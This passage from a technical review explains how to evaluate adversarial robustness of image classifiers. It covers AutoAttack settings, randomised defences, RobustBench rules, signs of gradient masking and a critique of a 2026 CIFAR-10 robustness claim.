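| FAB | 9, one per target label | 100 steps |
| Square Attack, which searches without gradients | 1 | 5,000 queries |

AutoAttack's twenty runs differ in loss, target label or search method, and none repeats another from a new random start. They vary this way because each attack does badly on some models. On one model, the cross-entropy attack left accuracy 89 points higher than the best attack did. Targeted Auto-PGD was the most reliable of the four attacks, never leaving accuracy more than 12 points higher than the best attack did.

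Fixed settings are workable because Auto-PGD adjusts its own step size. It begins with steps of 2ε, which can carry a pixel value from one edge of the box to the other. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if

- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or
- it left the step size unchanged at the last checkpoint and has not found a higher loss since.

After halving its step size, the attack continues from the best point found so far. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. With ε = 8/255, the step size starts at 16/255, and if the attack halves it at each of the first four checkpoints, it is 1/255 after step 70. Each move also includes a quarter of the previous move as momentum.

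Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD (three fixed step sizes, each with and without momentum). Every attack had 100 steps and five starts. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 of 43 models. On most of the models where it lost, steps of 2ε worked best. They suspect gradient masking in those models, and describe PGD with such large steps as an "informed random search".

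Fixed settings can also leave an attack too weak. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of the k-winners model, whose outputs jump when the image changes slightly, to 18.50%. Square Attack alone reduced it to 8.0% on 500 images, using ten runs of 10,000 queries instead of one run of 5,000. Croce and Hein, who developed AutoAttack, recommend it only as a minimal test. A year earlier, Carlini and colleagues had argued that default settings are never enough for a new defence, because researchers chose them by testing on earlier defences.

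Later work automates more of the tuning. Adaptive Auto Attack (2022) learns which starting directions work on a given model. In 2025, Yu and colleagues rescaled the loss before every step, and Doldo and colleagues stopped PGD early once it began to cycle. These methods adjust an attack that already has a usable gradient. They would not show that an attack should remove a component such as CrossMax, the score-combining rule that masked the gradients of a 2024 ensemble.

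### Randomised defences and RobustBench

AutoAttack has a separate version that uses EOT for classifiers whose output varies from call to call. Before each Auto-PGD step, it averages 20 gradients computed at the same point. It makes one untargeted run with each of the two losses. At 100 steps per run, this takes 4,000 gradient computations per image. In 2020, Croce and Hein also ran Square Attack on some of these models, judging each change by the average of 20 queries.

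They reported nine evaluations on CIFAR-10, covering six models:

| Model | Budget | Clean images | Developers' figure | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of noisy networks | 8/255 | 82.39% | 51.48% | 45.56% |
| ME-Net, adversarially trained | 8/255 | 84.9% | 52.8% | 26.3% |
| ME-Net | 8/255 | 87.2% | 40.8% | 18.2% |
| JEM-10 | 8/255 | 90.99% | 47.6% | 9.92% |
| JEM-1 | 8/255 | 92.31% | 41.8% | 8.15% |
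| JEM-0 | 8/255 | 92.82% | 19.8% | 6.36% |
| JEM-10 | 4/255 | 91.03% | 72.6% | 47.97% |
| JEM-1 | 4/255 | 92.34% | 67.1% | 45.49% |
| JEM-0 | 4/255 | 92.82% | 50.8% | 42.55% |

ME-Net hides random pixels and reconstructs the image. The JEM models differ in how many noisy refinement steps they apply before classification, and the developers' figures for these models are approximate.

AutoAttack lowered every figure, seven of them by more than ten points, but only the first three rows test the averaging. The JEM models contained so little randomness that Croce and Hein attacked JEM-0 without averaging, from five random starts, and reused those images on JEM-1 and JEM-10. For the other three models, they did not report results for a single gradient per step, so the table doesn't show how much of the drop came from averaging 20 samples.

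The cross-entropy loss gave the strongest single attack in all nine evaluations. Maximising it keeps lowering the model's confidence in the correct label even after the predicted label has changed. This helps when the perturbation must also work on random draws that the attack has not seen.

RobustBench avoids these complications by excluding randomised models. It accepts only classifiers that always return the same output for the same image, that generally have non-zero gradients, and that run no optimisation loop at test time. Its organisers argued that defences outside these limits usually make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust. Ranking models together also requires testing them with the same attack, and the standard AutoAttack would overestimate the robustness of many randomised models. RobustBench lists each accepted model's lowest known robust accuracy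 next to its accuracy under AutoAttack, so results from a stronger adaptive attack can correct an entry.

### Running the attack

An evaluator should tune the step size before adding restarts, since a restart with a bad step size mostly repeats the same failure. Croce and Hein's tests of PGD include two clear cases, both with 100 steps and five starts:

| Defence | Loss | Steps of ε/10 | Steps of ε/4 | Steps of 2ε |
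|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral adversarial training | scaled margin | 61.40% | 53.79% | 38.23% |
| "Free" adversarial training | cross-entropy | 44.45% | 45.60% | 48.83% |

The largest steps were best on the first model by 23 points but worst on the second by four points. Extra starts are unlikely to close a 23-point gap, however many are used.

Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps to check whether the attack succeeds more often. For perturbations of up to 8/255, they expect white-box attacks to stop improving within 100 to 1,000 steps, although they cite one case that needed a million. They also suggest checking once whether using at least ten random starts changes the result.

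Different attacks often break different images, so an evaluator should count an image as broken if any attack breaks it, instead of reporting the lowest average accuracy from a single attack. On the bilateral model, the four parts of AutoAttack left 59.09%, 33.61%, 31.19% and 64.22% accuracy separately, and 29.35% together. Counting this way also avoids a common confusion when comparing defences, where which model looks better depends on the attack.

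Comparisons between attacks should use equal compute, which can fairly be measured as the number of gradient computations per image (steps × samples per step × starts × target labels). An attack with 100 steps, ten samples per step and five starts uses 5,000, so an attack that doesn't average over samples should get 1,000 steps and five starts. The evaluator should also report the running time, since samples can run in parallel but steps can't. Compute need not be equal when testing a defence. Carlini and colleagues point out that hardly any real attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

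A result also needs a measure of its spread, and the evaluator should say what varied:

- Testing 1,000 images instead of 10,000 gives a margin of error of about three points either way when accuracy is near 50%, compared with one point.
- Attack seeds change which images a run breaks. The combined result of ten runs will nearly always be lower than the average of ten single runs, so a report should give both.
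- A randomised defence may answer differently when it sees the same adversarial images again. Croce and Hein's standard deviations, all below one point, cover only this variation, because they classified the same images five times.
- Training the model again can change its robustness much more than any of these.

When testing a randomised defence, the evaluator should first hold the random numbers fixed and attack the resulting deterministic model. If the attack fails, randomness cannot be the cause, so Carlini and colleagues advise repairing the attack before going further. Once it works, the evaluator can restore the randomness gradually and track how the success rate falls.

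The early attack on random resizing and padding worked on one fixed pattern but not on newly drawn ones, so randomness was the obstacle. PGD failed against even a single network with the denoising front ends that Boytsov and colleagues built, so averaging over a random choice of networks could not have solved the main problem.

A complete report gives the loss, the step size, how many steps, starts and samples the attack used, the number of random draws used for scoring, and what the attacker knows about the random numbers. Carlini and colleagues prefer reporting a few different, well-tuned attacks to reporting many near-identical ones.

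### Signs of gradient masking

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest an attack is failing because of the gradients:

- A single-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- Some images survive even when the attacker may change them without limit.
- A much larger budget does not make the attack more successful.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.

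For the last test, the evaluator draws at least 100,000 random points from the box around an image and classifies each. Random noise is a very weak attack when the gradients are good, so a gradient attack that does worse is almost certainly not working properly. Finding no adversarial points is much weaker evidence. If none of 100,000 points fools the model, the evaluator can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 100,000 points in the box are adversarial, but that can easily be true of an undefended network that PGD breaks immediately.

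Carlini and colleagues suggest a more demanding version that tries a few hundred thousand samples on each of about a hundred images. It starts with large random changes and, after each success, tries only smaller ones.

Athalye and colleagues warn that these signs may not detect every case of masking. They are also harder to interpret on randomised models. Carlini and colleagues noted in 2019 that randomness was the most common reason for gradient-free attacks to fail, so a white-box attack that beats one of them on a randomised model is weak evidence about the model's gradients. The sampling test can also count errors that the sampled noise did not cause. If the model mislabels the clean image on 2% of calls, 100,000 samples will produce about 2,000 wrong labels even if the sampled noise has no effect.

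### Counting successes on a random classifier

The same mistake can affect any iterative attack. Suppose a classifier mislabels a certain clean image on 2% of calls, and an evaluator checks the label once after each of 50 attack steps, stopping at the first error. Even if the attack never changes a pixel, the chance of recording a success is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 64%

On 1,000 such images, the evaluator would report a robust accuracy of about 36% for a classifier that is right 98% of the time. Stronger settings make the error worse. With ten restarts there are 500 checks, and nearly every image would seem broken.

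*Stochastic Security* describes this problem with a defence that puts each image through 1,500 noisy updates before classifying it. The defence averages the class scores over several noisy copies. With about ten copies, many images changed label from one evaluation to the next, but with about 150 the defence consistently labelled those images correctly. Earlier evaluations of randomised defences had used either a single copy or the same number the attack used for its gradients, typically 10 to 30.

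Evaluators can use several rules to decide whether an image is broken. The table gives the chance that an image counts as broken under each rule, for three images that the classifier mislabels on 2%, 40% and 60% of calls.

| Rule | 2% | 40% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 2% | 40% | 60% |
| At least one error in 50 calls | 64% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Ten errors in ten calls | almost 0% | 0.01% | 0.6% |
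| Majority of 11 calls | almost 0% | 25% | 75% |
| Majority of 151 calls | almost 0% | 0.6% | 99.4% |

If the real system answers each query with one random draw, the best measure is the average error rate over repeated trials on the finished adversarial image. One call per image gives the right average over a large test set, and more calls make it more precise. Requiring ten errors out of ten, as Athalye and colleagues did for some of their attacks, leaves little doubt that an attack works. But it is a poor measure of robustness, because an image that the defence misclassifies 60% of the time nearly always counts as a success for the defence.

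A majority vote is appropriate if the real system also votes. It needs enough calls to be stable, since a vote over 11 calls is wrong a quarter of the time on the 40% image. Even with 151 calls, repeating the vote after each of 50 steps gives a 26% chance of at least one wrong majority on that image. It is safer to finish the search, choose one perturbation and score it on draws not used to choose it.

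The classifier in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* takes a vote over 100 samples and rejects images without a clear enough winner. The paper estimates a 0.45% chance that an image it counts as correct would get a wrong label. The randomness enters near the end of the network, so taking 100 samples adds only 2% to the computation. A diffusion purifier would have to clean the whole image again for each sample.

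The same paper suggests drawing the random vectors once and reusing them for every test image. This removes the counting error but makes the classifier deterministic. A white-box attacker should then know and use the vectors. The result would not apply to a system that draws new vectors, because an attack computed with fixed vectors may fail when they change.

### A claim of 76.63% on CIFAR-10

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, September 2026) reported 76.63% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 for a model trained without adversarial examples. The paper lists two leading RobustBench models at 73.71% and 75.28% under standard AutoAttack. Training the 73.71% model took about 358 times as much computation as training the paper's model.

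Their network replaces ordinary neurons with oscillators, small rotating vectors that pull their neighbours towards a common direction over several steps. The oscillators start in random states, so the output varies. Before learning the labels, the network learns to predict its own representation of one altered version of an image from another. These are the main results:

| Test | Oscillators only | With predictive pretraining |
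|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 84.99% | 86.81% |
| Randomised AutoAttack, 20 samples per step | 64.98% | 76.63% |
| PGD, 100 steps, five starts, five samples per step | – | 76.10% |
| Square Attack | – | 81.81% |
| PGD transferred from a ResNet-50 | 67.05% | 70.59% |

The last row is the most troubling because a transfer attack, computed on a different network without the target's weights, did six points better than AutoAttack, which had them. This is a sign of gradient masking. It appears only after the pretraining, since AutoAttack was the stronger attack on the network with oscillators alone. The pretraining raised accuracy by 11.65 points under AutoAttack but by only 3.54 under the transfer attack, so much of the apparent gain may come from less useful gradients.

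Habibi and colleagues acknowledge the transfer result and say that stronger adaptive attacks may lower the accuracy further. They do not report the share of images classified correctly under both attacks. That share would be about 70.6% if PGD broke only images that the transfer attack also broke, and about 59.9% if the two attacks broke entirely different images. Both figures are below those for the two RobustBench models.

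They cite Square Attack's weaker result as evidence against gradient masking. That would be reasonable for a deterministic model, but randomness can disrupt a search that compares scores. They also take the steady fall in accuracy under longer PGD runs as a sign that the gradients are informative. Accuracy was 79.80% with 10 steps, 77.90% with 20, 76.51% with 50 and 76.10% with 100. Doubling the steps from 50 to 100 still broke more images, so the attack had not quite converged.

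A version with fixed rather than random starting states, and slightly different training settings, scored 76.81%, so the randomness probably contributes little to the robustness. That version could also be tested with the standard AutoAttack, which includes targeted runs, but the paper reports no such test.

Large differences between training runs also need an explanation. The main result is an average over five trained models, with a standard deviation of 0.76 points. But an appendix lists two runs with identical listed settings and robust accuracies of 75.85% and 30.13%. This may be a misprint, but if it isn't, training is far less reliable than the main result suggests.

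The paper claims a lead of 5.34 points over the best earlier randomised defence, DiffPure, which it lists at 71.29% under the same version of AutoAttack. Lee and Kim had already reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 46.84% in 2023 by computing better gradients. Carlini and colleagues advise comparing a new defence with the lowest accuracy found for the old one. Using Lee and Kim's figure would increase the claimed lead, but it also shows that the randomised AutoAttack can overestimate a defence's accuracy by more than 20 points.

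Habibi and colleagues did not report accuracy at larger budgets or run the test with 100,000 random samples. They also tried only one surrogate. Carlini and colleagues recommend a surrogate as similar to the target as possible, and a good candidate is the version of Habibi and colleagues' network whose oscillators have four dimensions instead of two. It classifies 92.06% of clean images correctly but only 0.03% under AutoAttack. If adversarial examples computed on that version also fool the two-dimensional one, most of the reported robustness is gradient masking.
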